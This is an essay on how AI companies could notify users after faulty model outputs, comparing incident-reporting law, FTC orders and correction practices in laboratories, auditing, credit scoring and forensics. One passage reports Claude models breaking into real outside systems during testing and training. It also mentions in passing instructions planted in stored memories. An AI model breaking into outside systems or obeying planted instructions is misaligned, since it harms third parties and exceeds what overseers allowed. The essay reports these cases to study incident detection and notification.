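These duties will have little effect for some time. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 depends on the same definition of high risk, so companies will have few incidents to report under it before those dates. A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system anyway. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose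 models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it doesn't require them to tell users either.

The American laws in the table apply to developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

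A nine-day fault that doubled painkiller doses would probably not have to be reported under these state laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over a model, if either leads to injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident, through one of a few listed causes such as help with making a biological weapon. People could end up in hospital from the wrong dose without the fault meeting any part of that definition.

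There is a reasonable case for sending such reports only to officials. If a model has helped someone plan a biological attack, the police and health agencies can respond, while an email to every user would alarm people and might spread the idea. Companies may also report more fully when they expect the report to stay private. These arguments are much weaker when a model has given bad advice, because the person who received it is usually best placed to prevent harm.

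Proposed laws follow much the same pattern. By the end of July, both chambers in Massachusetts had passed versions of a bill that would require reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main proposals in Congress in late 2026 would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

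State legislators have shown more interest in standing warnings. Steptoe reports that both chambers in New York passed a bill requiring generative AI systems to display a warning that their outputs may be inaccurate. The attorneys general ask for something similar in item 4, although experiments with warning banners give little reason to expect such warnings to help much. Bills that would have made companies liable for a chatbot's misleading information failed in New York and Illinois. The Illinois bill would have covered harm to third parties as well as users, and given companies a financial reason to warn people before they acted on a bad answer.

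### A Virginia bill about harm to users

Virginia nearly passed a law covering the kind of harm that the frontier laws omit. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), in the version of 17 February, applies to public chatbots with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, except those used only for customer service. It defines a "covered harm" as even one user's death, suicide attempt, self-harm needing medical attention, psychiatric emergency leading to urgent treatment, or serious physical injury needing medical attention.

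When a company learns that a user has suffered such a harm because of conversations with its chatbot, it must report the harm to the state attorney general within 15 days. The report must give the relevant dates if known, describe the incident, explain why the company connects it with the chatbot, and list what the company did in response. The company may add or correct information within another 60 days. Reports are confidential, though the attorney general may publish statistics that don't identify users or reveal trade secrets.

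If a user took a double dose of painkillers on the chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital, the bill would require the company to tell the attorney general about that one user. Thousands of others might have the same wrong dose in their chat histories, but the company would not have to tell them, and the attorney general could publish only aggregate figures. The duty to report would also begin only when the company actually knew of an injury, which would again give it a reason not to look for injuries.

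The bill does require several messages to users, but none would tell them that an earlier answer was wrong. Users would see a permanent notice that the chatbot is not human, with pop-up reminders at login, after every 30 minutes of continuous use, and whenever they asked for medical, financial or legal advice. A user who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or an acute mental health crisis would get details of crisis services. If the company knew that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would also have to make reasonable efforts to alert the emergency services within 24 hours.

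The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 1 on 17 February 2026. On 2 March a committee of the lower house postponed it to the next session, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). Cardinal News linked the delay to the Trump administration's threat to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Steptoe lists the bill as failed. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, Kira Allmann said legislators had sent two failed bills on companion chatbots and minors, one from each chamber, for further study. The Senate bill was presumably SB 796, so it could return with changes. One useful change would be to let the attorney general order notice to other users who received the same dangerous output.

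### Two orders to write to past customers

Unlike these legislators, the FTC has made AI companies contact individual customers. The first was DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

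The Federal Trade Commission said in its announcement of the final order that this notice would be about the settlement. In letters to members of the public who had commented on the case, however, the Federal Trade Commission (2025) said it would be about the limitations of the service's law-related features. A notice about those limitations would be much more useful to a subscriber who had relied on a contract the chatbot had drafted, because it would give them a reason to have the contract checked. But some of the documents would have been more than three years old by the time the notice went out.

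The other company, Workado, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is close to random guessing. When it announced the final order, the FTC said Workado had claimed to use a wide range of material to develop the tool, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model was allegedly trained to classify only academic writing.

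The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, in the version proposed in April 2025, sets out how Workado must carry out the notification:

1. It identifies everyone who subscribed to its detection tools, using any contact information it holds or controls. This includes people who subscribe up to a year after the order.
2. It emails each of them a notice in a form that the FTC has written.
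3. It finishes within 180 days of the order, or within 30 days of identifying anyone it finds later.
4. It reports to the FTC every year and at the end, under penalty of perjury, how many eligible customers it identified and how many it notified. If the FTC asks for the underlying customer data, Workado has ten days to supply it.

If Workado fails to send the notices or provide the information, the FTC will treat the failure as a continuing violation of the order. An order about an AI output fault could copy most of this procedure. The sworn count is especially useful because a company that reports identifying 200,000 people and notifying 90,000 has to explain the difference. The 180-day limit would need to be far shorter for dangerous medical advice.

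The orders are less satisfactory on who gets the notice. Workado only has to write to subscribers, but the person harmed by an AI detector's mistake is often a student or freelance writer wrongly accused of using AI, who may never have subscribed to the tool or even heard of it. The notice is about the company's accuracy claims, so a teacher who receives it must work out alone that an earlier accusation against a student may have been unfounded.

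### Whether honest advertising would protect a company

Both orders rest on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC relied on the ban on deceptive practices. An advertiser that makes a factual claim implies that it has evidence for it, so a claim made without evidence can be deceptive even if no one can show that a particular answer was wrong. Both companies settled, so no court tested the agency's reasoning.

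Because the theory is about advertising, the remedies are too. A privacy group asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn users about possible errors in its legal advice, and an AI policy group asked for audits of the chatbot and its underlying model. The FTC declined both requests, partly because it thought the order's existing terms suited the allegations. Under this theory, a company that advertised its model honestly would not have to notify anyone if a later training change made the model's advice dangerous.

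Most companies do make claims about their products, however. OpenAI announced the April 2025 update as "more intuitive and effective", which is probably too vague to be deceptive. But if a company promotes its chatbot as a reliable source of health information, a fault could make that claim false. A company can also deceive customers by leaving out a fact they need in order to understand what it has told them. If it keeps making the health claim after discovering that its model has been doubling doses, the FTC would have a good argument that its silence about the fault is misleading.

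The ban on *unfair* practices doesn't depend on advertising. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Failing to warn people about the double dose seems to meet this test. The injury is physical, users can't see that thousands of others got the same wrong answer, and keeping quiet has no obvious benefit to consumers. The test would be harder to meet for a failure to warn people about a week of flattery, because FTC policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

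State law also allows claims that generally don't require a false advertisement. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes two of these, product liability and negligence, as well as claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The product liability claim depends on whether a chatbot is a product.

In a 1984 decision, the FTC applied the unfairness test to International Harvester, whose petrol-driven tractors could spray hot fuel from the tank if someone loosened the cap. The company had known about the danger for years without adequately warning owners. The FTC held that this silence was unfair. It did not find the silence deceptive, because the company had said nothing misleading about the tractors. It issued no order, because International Harvester had already written to the owners.

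## How laboratories, auditors and health services withdraw a wrong result

Blood test reports and auditors' opinions on company accounts consist only of information. If one is wrong, there is no object to send back, and the harm comes from what people do after reading it. Repairing a faulty analyser does not help a patient whose wrong potassium reading is still on file. OpenAI was in much the same position after it restored the older GPT-4o. The problem sometimes arises in medical device recalls too, but laboratories and auditors meet it often enough to have standing rules, which makes them the closest precedents for an AI company.

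### Correcting a laboratory report

A US clinical laboratory has three duties when it finds an error in a result it has already reported. Under 42 CFR 493.1291(k), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it must:

1. promptly notify the person who ordered the test and, "if applicable", the individual using the result;
2. promptly issue a corrected report to the same people;
3. keep a copy of the original report as well as the corrected one.

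Guidance for government inspectors defines "errors" to include wrong patient names, normal ranges and interpretations, as well as wrong numbers. The corrected report must also make clear that it is a correction, because a doctor might otherwise mistake it for the result of a second test.

The rule applies even to harmless errors. A laboratory that reported a slightly wrong sodium level must correct it even if no doctor would have acted differently, although inspectors consider the extent of the error when they judge whether the laboratory was prompt enough. Laboratories can follow such a strict rule because each result concerns one patient and a named person ordered it. An AI company could not correct every wrong answer this way.

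An AI company could easily copy the duty to keep both the original and the corrected version, however. If it quietly replaced faulty answers in people's chat histories with better ones, users could no longer see what they had relied on.

The patient usually hears about a laboratory error from the doctor, if at all. This is reasonable because the doctor knows whether the wrong result led to a treatment, but the patient then depends on the doctor to pass the news on.

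### When an auditor withdraws a report

Auditors do apply a threshold. Banks and investors rely on the auditor's report that accompanies a company's accounts, and sometimes the auditor later learns of facts that would have changed it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, covers this situation in the PCAOB's *AS 2905*. The procedure runs as follows:

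1. The auditor finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the new information is reliable and whether the facts already existed at the date of the report.
2. If so, the auditor considers whether the facts would have affected the report, and whether people who are relying on the accounts, or are likely to, would attach importance to them. The auditor goes further only if both are true.
3. The auditor advises the client company to tell those people, normally by issuing revised accounts. If the revision needs a long investigation, the company should tell them not to rely on the old accounts and that new ones will follow.
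4. The auditor takes steps to make sure that the company has done this.
5. If the company refuses, the auditor informs every member of its board. Then, unless a lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor tells the regulators and everyone known to be relying on the report that they should stop.

Auditors rarely know who a company's shareholders are, so the last step usually means telling the regulator and asking it to spread the word.

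An auditor has no duty to keep looking for problems after the report comes out. But if information arrives that would have prompted an investigation during the audit, the auditor must still investigate it. This would be a good rule for AI companies, which otherwise have a reason not to search their logs. Under it, a company would investigate any complaint about a released model that its engineers would have followed up before release.

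The interim message in the third step is even more useful, because an AI company can rarely tell quickly which answers were wrong. Someone who learns on Monday that the weekend's advice about medication is unreliable can call a pharmacist that day, before the investigation finishes. When auditors have to send such a message themselves, the PCAOB says it should be precise and factual, without comments on anyone's conduct or motives.

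The standard protects only people who are relying on the accounts now or may do so later, so it does not help an investor who has already sold at a loss. This limit would be as unsuitable for medical advice as the old exception for listeners who had already acted on a false statement.

### When the result was right at the time

Both rules deal with reports that were wrong when they went out. In genetics, a result can be sound when reported and out of date a few years later. A test may find a variant, a difference in someone's DNA, that nobody yet understands, and the laboratory reports it as "of uncertain significance". As evidence from other patients accumulates, the laboratory may reclassify the variant as harmless or as a cause of disease, which raises the question of whether somebody should contact the patient.

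*Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing* (Mersch, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covers 1.45 million people tested by one commercial laboratory between 2006 and 2016. The laboratory issued nearly 60,000 amended reports. It reclassified 7.7% of the distinct variants it had first called uncertain, about nine in ten of them as harmless or probably harmless.

The case for recontact rests mainly on the other tenth. A woman who learns that her variant raises her risk of breast cancer can have extra screening or preventive surgery, and her relatives can be tested. The main objection is the burden on clinics, which have little staff time or money to trace former patients, whose addresses go out of date. Some patients would rather not hear, and a laboratory may reclassify the same variant again. For most people, learning that an uncertain variant is harmless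 changes little, though it could spare someone an operation. A legal duty to recontact would also be open-ended, because research continues.

Professional bodies generally consider recontact desirable but not a strict duty. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, in *Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (2019), treats it as a responsibility shared by the laboratory, the clinician who ordered the test and the patient. The European Society of Human Genetics' recommendations of the same year describe recontact about clinically significant new information as justifiable and, where possible, desirable, and suggest that health systems consider setting money aside for it. For research participants, the American Society of Human Genetics encourages researchers to pass on important reinterpretations they learn of but does not expect them to search for new ones.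 Sharing the responsibility is fair to overstretched clinics, but it also lets each party assume that another has made contact.

A new AI model that gives better answers than its predecessor is like a reclassified genetic variant. The company need not write to everyone who used the old model. But if it happens to learn that a particular piece of past advice now looks dangerous, the genetics guidance suggests that it should at least try to tell the people it can easily reach.

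### Wrong heart-risk scores in English surgeries

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Thousands of English GP practices used it inside SystmOne, a medical records system from the software company TPP. In April 2016 TPP found errors that could have affected scores since 2009. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool had lacked some clinical codes before TPP integrated it, and TPP made further mistakes when matching one set of medical codes to another. TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. GPs who cleared the calculator and entered the patient's details by hand got the right score.

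Most of the errors were small. They mattered chiefly when they moved a patient across the line at which doctors consider treatment, which for statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) was a 10% risk, or 20% before 2014. Geddes, in *In full*, a letter to practices from NHS England, explained that TPP had produced reports with new scores from the repaired calculator. The letter set out an order of priority for reviewing patients:

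1. Patients not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, together with those who had scored below 20% but had another condition that called for statins.
2. Patients not taking statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients taking statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. Patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

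NHS England's advisers wanted every patient with a clinically significant error to be told what had happened and how, what it meant for their care and what they could do. Some could be told at a routine visit, while others needed a phone call or an appointment. The letter included templates for writing to patients. A national health data agency would trace patients who had moved to a practice with different software and send both scores to their new GP.

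Statins lower cholesterol, so for patients already taking them, a low score in 2016 could mean either that they had never needed the drug or that it was working. AI companies will also encounter cases where following advice has destroyed the evidence needed to check it. The advisers told GPs to admit that nobody knew the patient's true untreated score, and to let the patient choose between staying on statins and trying to do without them.

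GPs worried about the workload and about alarming people. One told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that patients might stop taking their statins when they heard about the fault. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), told patients in a statement to keep taking their medicines and said that GPs would contact those with incorrect scores. This was about two months after TPP found the errors, and up to seven years after a patient had received a wrong score. The statement and the letter both date from the start of the reviews, so they are evidence of a sensible plan but not of how many patients GPs eventually told.

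### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Until 8 April, some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one, which distorted measures such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. In a consent order, the CFPB (2025), the federal consumer finance regulator, cited Equifax's own finding that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. The regulator thought thousands might have received worse credit offers as a result.

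Equifax reportedly began telling lenders in May. It did not tell the people whose scores were wrong, and two senators and a member of the House complained about this in an August letter on the U.S. Senate's website (2022). Some lenders were trying to reprice loans or let rejected applicants reapply, but interest rates had risen in the meantime. In its public statement, Equifax advised anyone who thought the error had affected their application to contact the lender. Few applicants could have known that a date on a server was wrong, because they saw only a rejection or an interest rate.

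Equifax was able to write to consumers. In August and September 2022, it sent letters to 37,651 people about duplicate reporting. The CFPB describes a separate coding error in spring 2022 that duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files.

People with wrong scores were due to be notified individually only because of a lawsuit. According to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a federal court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 to a $100 million settlement for about four million people whose scores or underlying data the error had changed. Equifax denies breaking the law. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) gave an administrator 42 days from that approval, until 28 September 2026, to start emailing them. That deadline was almost four and a half years after the error ended. People without a working email address would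 get letters.

The agreement defines the group by an analysis that Equifax carried out in 2022, so the company could have started compiling a mailing list then. The draft notice for the settlement website explains how to claim a payment, which the plaintiffs estimate at $95 to $280. A notice in 2022 could have helped someone challenge a rejection or renegotiate a car loan.

The CFPB classed the coding error as an unfair practice, partly because consumers could not avoid the error or the "method and speed" of Equifax's response. This supports the argument that a slow response to a faulty model could also be unfair, but the order did not treat the failure to tell consumers as a separate violation.

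### The FBI's hair testimony

Before DNA testing became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from a crime scene could have come from the defendant. The method cannot single out one person, but examiners often gave juries the impression that it nearly could. The government has reviewed this kind of evidence twice and has done a poor job of notifying the defendants.

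The first review, from 1996 to 2004, covered 13 examiners whose work in several fields had been criticized. In *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (2014), the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found serious deficiencies in how the Justice Department and the FBI had designed and managed the review. The FBI took nearly five years to identify more than 60 defendants on death row whose cases involved these examiners, according to AP's *Watchdog report faults FBI laboratory probe*. States executed at least three of these defendants before the FBI identified them. At least one would not have been eligible for the death penalty without the FBI's flawed work, according to The Charlotte Observer's *FBI malfeasance undercuts death penalty* (2014).

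Independent scientists were to review 402 convictions in which the evidence looked especially doubtful. The inspector general could confirm that prosecutors had passed on the findings in only 15 of them, just under 4%. Some of the other defendants may have learned of the findings without any record of it, but nobody had made sure that they did. Justice Department officials believed they had met their obligations by alerting prosecutors and did not have to inform defendants directly, according to *Convicted defendants left uninformed of forensic flaws found by Justice Dept*. Lawyers for John Norman Huffington, who was serving a life sentence for a double killing, said they learned of the findings from The Washington Post.

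The second review dealt only with hair comparisons. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, from the national association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), reports that officials identified nearly 3,000 cases and had reviewed about 500 by March 2015. Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that examiners made erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of 268 trials in which they had testified against the defendant. These included 33 of the 35 death-penalty cases, and nine of the defendants sentenced to death had already been executed. According to Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of 28 examiners had made such statements in court or in their reports.

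This time officials notified defendants, but had notified only 23, including 14 in death-penalty cases, when the review stopped in August 2013. The Innocence Project's *Bumps in the Road for Hair Microscopy Case Review* reports that the FBI blamed a disagreement with the Justice Department over which scientific standards to apply. By the time the review resumed, many of the trials were decades old.

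An overstated hair comparison does not mean the defendant is innocent, because the jury may have had plenty of other evidence. But only a court can properly decide whether the testimony made a difference, and it cannot do so if the defence never hears of the error. A prosecutor who would have to defend the conviction is a bad choice to notify the defence.

### How far a chatbot company can follow these practices

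In all three cases, the people at risk were affected third parties. Patients, borrowers and defendants suffered if the results that GPs, lenders and prosecutors used were wrong. News of an error therefore had to go through intermediaries, some of whom could be trusted much more than others. A GP has a duty to the patient and can explain what a changed score means. A lender wants to keep its customers but may not want to reopen its loans. AS 2905 is stricter about intermediaries than the laboratory rule, because it requires the auditor to check that the client has passed on the news and to take over if the client refuses.

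Someone who uses ChatGPT at home receives the answer directly, so OpenAI can contact them without an intermediary. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the GP, who can check a patient's records and work out what the error means for that person.

A chatbot company also knows less about who relied on a result. Doctors order tests for a reason, so a laboratory can assume they rely on the results. From 15 December 2026, the PCAOB's *AS 2901* will require auditors to respond to deficiencies in their own finished audits unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. A report in the audited company's latest filing with the securities regulator normally counts as relied on. A chatbot company that sees a question about statins may not know whether it came from a patient, a student or a novelist. It could reasonably presume reliance when people describe their own symptoms, debts or contracts.

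It is harder to establish whether the fault would have changed a decision. TPP and Equifax could run the repaired formula on patients' and borrowers' data and see whose scores changed. A general chatbot can give different advice when asked the same question twice, so a different answer after the repair does not prove that the fault was responsible. Advice about the maximum dose of a painkiller can be checked against a reference book, but often there is no authoritative answer to compare with, as when someone asks whether to leave their husband.

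A laboratory must issue a corrected result, but for many conversations the company cannot. It can still tell people not to rely on the old result, as auditors' clients do during an investigation. Errors are easier to correct when a model has one narrow task. If a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients, staff can rerun the rankings, find the patients whose place would have changed, and have a doctor call them.

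## Finding out who received the faulty outputs

A company that has just discovered a fault usually has a few complaints and a guess about the cause. It still has to turn these into a list of people to contact. For the nine-day fault that doubled painkiller doses, the search might go like this:

1. **Fix the time window and the model version.** Engineers establish when the faulty update reached its first user and when the repair reached the last. Both can take a day or more to spread.
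2. **Match them to the serving logs.** These record which version of the model answered each request, so the company can pull out every conversation that involved the faulty one.
3. **Narrow the list.** The company searches those conversations for the drug's names, and then for doses above the maximum.
4. **Rerun a sample.** Engineers put some of the same questions to the repaired model to see which answers change.
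5. **Match conversations to people.** The company links each remaining conversation to an account, and the account to an email address or phone.

Narrowing the list is easy when the fault leaves a distinctive mark, as the insurer's poisoned page of guidance would. Planted instructions often have fixed wording, so engineers can search users' stored memories for it. Sycophancy leaves no such mark, because a model can flatter people in many different ways. To find it, the company needs a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by whether the fault probably affected them.

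### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, bugs degraded the answers of several of Anthropic's Claude models. The company's status notices in *Model output quality* (2025) describe two of the bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

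Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the earlier bug began. Part of the delay may be because a bug that affects few requests is hard to distinguish from a model's ordinary bad answers. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the causes. It announced the two bugs on 9 September, and three days later said the second had also affected an older model, Opus 3. An email to the known affected users on 9 September would therefore have missed those who used Opus 3.

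The status page told users which products the incident had affected, and on 17 September it linked to a technical postmortem of three issues. The notices give no number of people affected, and a percentage of requests is a poor guide to one. Suppose that a bug spoils 1% of requests at random and that a typical user sends 50 requests while it lasts. The chance that this user gets at least one bad answer is

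*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39*

so a fault in 1% of requests would reach about 39% of users. If the system instead kept sending the same people to the same faulty server, far fewer users would be affected, but each would get many more bad answers. Only records of which server handled each request can settle which of these happened.

In 2026, Anthropic gave a more detailed account of a similar episode in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic wrote that three separate changes had worsened its coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products. The last column of the table lists how a company could identify the affected sessions in each case.

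| Change | Dates | Sessions to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those that ran on the new default |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those that a user resumed after more than an hour's break |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its replies short | 16 to 20 April | All of them |

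A company could find all these sessions from their times, their settings and the version of the program each person had installed, without reading anyone's code. The version matters because Anthropic fixed the bug in a new release on 10 April, and people who hadn't updated may still have had the problem after that date.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users' complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm its cause.

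Anthropic explained all this in a public post and, on 23 April, reset the usage limits of every subscriber. The reset compensated people without having to identify them, but it would not have helped a programmer decide which code to recheck. The bug had left the model with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, so a message listing the affected sessions would have been useful to anyone who had kept code from them. The case for notifying users individually is weaker for the change in default effort, because Anthropic announced that change inside the product at the time and users could reverse it.

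Other status notices are vaguer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra produced malformed or unexpected answers for about ten and a half hours, the notice relayed by IsDown, a service that tracks status pages, mentioned only "some customers".

### What the repaired model would have said

Some questions, such as whether to quit a job, have no reference answer, so the company has to estimate what a sound model would have said. A single rerun proves little because a model's answers vary, so engineers should put each sampled question to both the faulty and sound versions many times and compare how often each answer appears.

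Suppose the faulty version advised quitting in 70% of runs and the repaired version in 50%. If the fault only ever pushed people towards quitting, about 20 of every 70 people who got that advice would otherwise have got different advice. Nobody can tell which 20, so the company can only say that, for each of the 70, there is about a 29% chance that the fault changed the advice. That figure is an upper limit for *p*, the chance of a material effect, in the earlier rule for deciding whether to send a notice.

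The comparison is fair only if engineers can recreate the original conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what this takes: the exact version of the model and the software around it, settings such as the random seed, and everything the model read, including the system prompt and any web pages. If a company deletes a faulty model as soon as it has a replacement, it can no longer measure what the fault did.

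Anthropic used a related method on Claude Code. Its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect, and one test showed that the instruction to be brief lowered performance by 3%. That average loss justified withdrawing the instruction, but it is almost no help in identifying whose work suffered. For a fault like this, the company can honestly tell people only that they used the product during the affected days.

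### How many notices would go to the wrong people

Automated searches can cover hundreds of millions of records. In 2026 Anthropic searched records of its own tests and training, not customers' chats, for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, found later. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic notified the affected parties.

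The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and calls Anthropic's report a detailed account of "how expensive knowing is". It also says that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale.

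Searching for affected users also produces errors, and the number of errors depends heavily on how common the fault was. The table uses invented figures for a service with 1,000,000 users and a classifier that finds 90% of affected users.

| Users affected | Unaffected users wrongly flagged | Correct notices | Mistaken notices | Affected users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
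| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 |

If *a* is the share of users affected, *s* the share of them that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of unaffected users it wrongly flags, then the share of notices that go to the right people is

*a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × f)*

This comes to 48% in the top row, 90% in the middle and 8% in the bottom. The bottom figure is lower than the top one because there are a tenth as many affected users to find among almost the same number of unaffected ones, not because the classifier is worse.

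These error rates are per user, and a company can easily make the mistake of measuring them per conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of conversations and each user had 20 of them, it could flag about 18% of unaffected users, resulting in around 180,000 mistaken notices. A second check on everything the first one flags can prevent many mistaken notices. If it kept 95% of the correct cases in the top row and 10% of the mistaken ones, the company would send 8,550 correct notices and 990 mistaken ones. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes, but a fluent wrong answer might well cause both to make the same one.

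Whether to search for the affected people depends on how searching compares with writing to everyone who used the model during the window. In the earlier painkiller example, an affected person had a 30% chance of acting on a notice and so avoiding a $5,000 loss. Reaching one such person is therefore worth $1,500, and each notice costs $1. Suppose all 1,000,000 users were active during the window.

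- If 1% were affected, writing to everyone brings a net benefit of $14 million. Using the classifier brings about $13.5 million, even if the search itself is free, because it misses 1,000 people.
- If 0.1% were affected, writing to everyone brings $500,000, and using the classifier brings about $1.3 million.

So for a dangerous fault that affected many people, the company may do best to skip the search and write to everyone in the window. The search is worth much more for a rare fault. But if people were slightly less likely to act on a general message, say 28% instead of 30%, using the classifier would be better for the common fault too. A company can avoid the choice by sending a specific warning to the people it has flagged and a more general one to everyone else in the window, which costs hardly more than sending them all the same message.

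The harm from a mistaken notice also varies. Someone who never got a wrong dose loses a couple of minutes checking. A message implying that the recipient had asked about suicide could frighten them, or their family if it appeared on a shared tablet. The classifier should therefore flag cases freely for the painkiller and much more cautiously for suicide. In both cases, the message should say only that the fault *may* have affected the recipient.

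### When there is no record or no address

All this depends on the company still having the conversations. The table summarises current terms from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Service | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
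| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days; up to two years if automated systems flag a breach of the usage policy |
| Claude through the API | Normally up to 30 days; not at all under a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days, including for most businesses that otherwise have zero retention |

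Some faults take longer than 30 days to notice. By the time Anthropic announced the two bugs on 9 September 2025, a 30-day limit would already have removed API records from the first five days of the earlier bug. If the January 2026 incident had happened in ordinary API traffic, the records would have been deleted long before August. A company should therefore suspend routine deletion of the relevant records as soon as it suspects a fault, even before confirming it.

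Some retained records are of little use for notification. If users allow Anthropic to train on their chats, it may keep the chats for up to five years, but in de-identified form. These copies could help engineers understand a fault but not work out whom to warn.

Under zero retention, a developer keeps no record of the content, so the business customer has to do the search, if it kept its own record. Customers need to plan for this. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for large organisations for 30 days, and tells customers who want them for longer to download them continuously.

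Both companies have recently made their terms less absolute, mainly to catch misuse. Anthropic introduced the 30-day minimum for its most capable models in June 2026 because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It has since let eligible businesses use its Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, and is introducing an option for them to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. The policy tracker ConductAtlas reports that since May OpenAI may also keep deleted business conversations beyond 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. That wording seems broad enough to cover an investigation into dangerous advice that a business passed on to its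 customers.

Even with full records, a company may have no way to contact the people who received faulty outputs. People can use ChatGPT without logging in, as a status report in IsDown's *ChatGPT availability degraded for free and logged out users* (2026) confirms. The company might show them a message if they return in the same browser, but otherwise has to rely on public notice. The developer of a model that people download and run on their own computers normally sees none of their conversations. It can post a warning where people download the model and identify the faulty version precisely enough for them to check their copy.

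### The objection to reading private conversations

Searching private conversations about medication or self-harm is intrusive, and it would produce a list of vulnerable people that someone could steal, demand in a lawsuit or use for advertising. Users who learned of the searches might stop asking a chatbot about the subjects where they most need reliable answers.

In 2025, a court order made OpenAI preserve chats that users thought they had deleted. VentureBeat reported that one user's indignant post about it drew more than a million views. Keeping chats for a lawsuit is harder to accept than searching them to protect the people who wrote them. But users were angry largely because they discovered that the company had not done what they expected, and a warning based on a secret search could provoke the same reaction.

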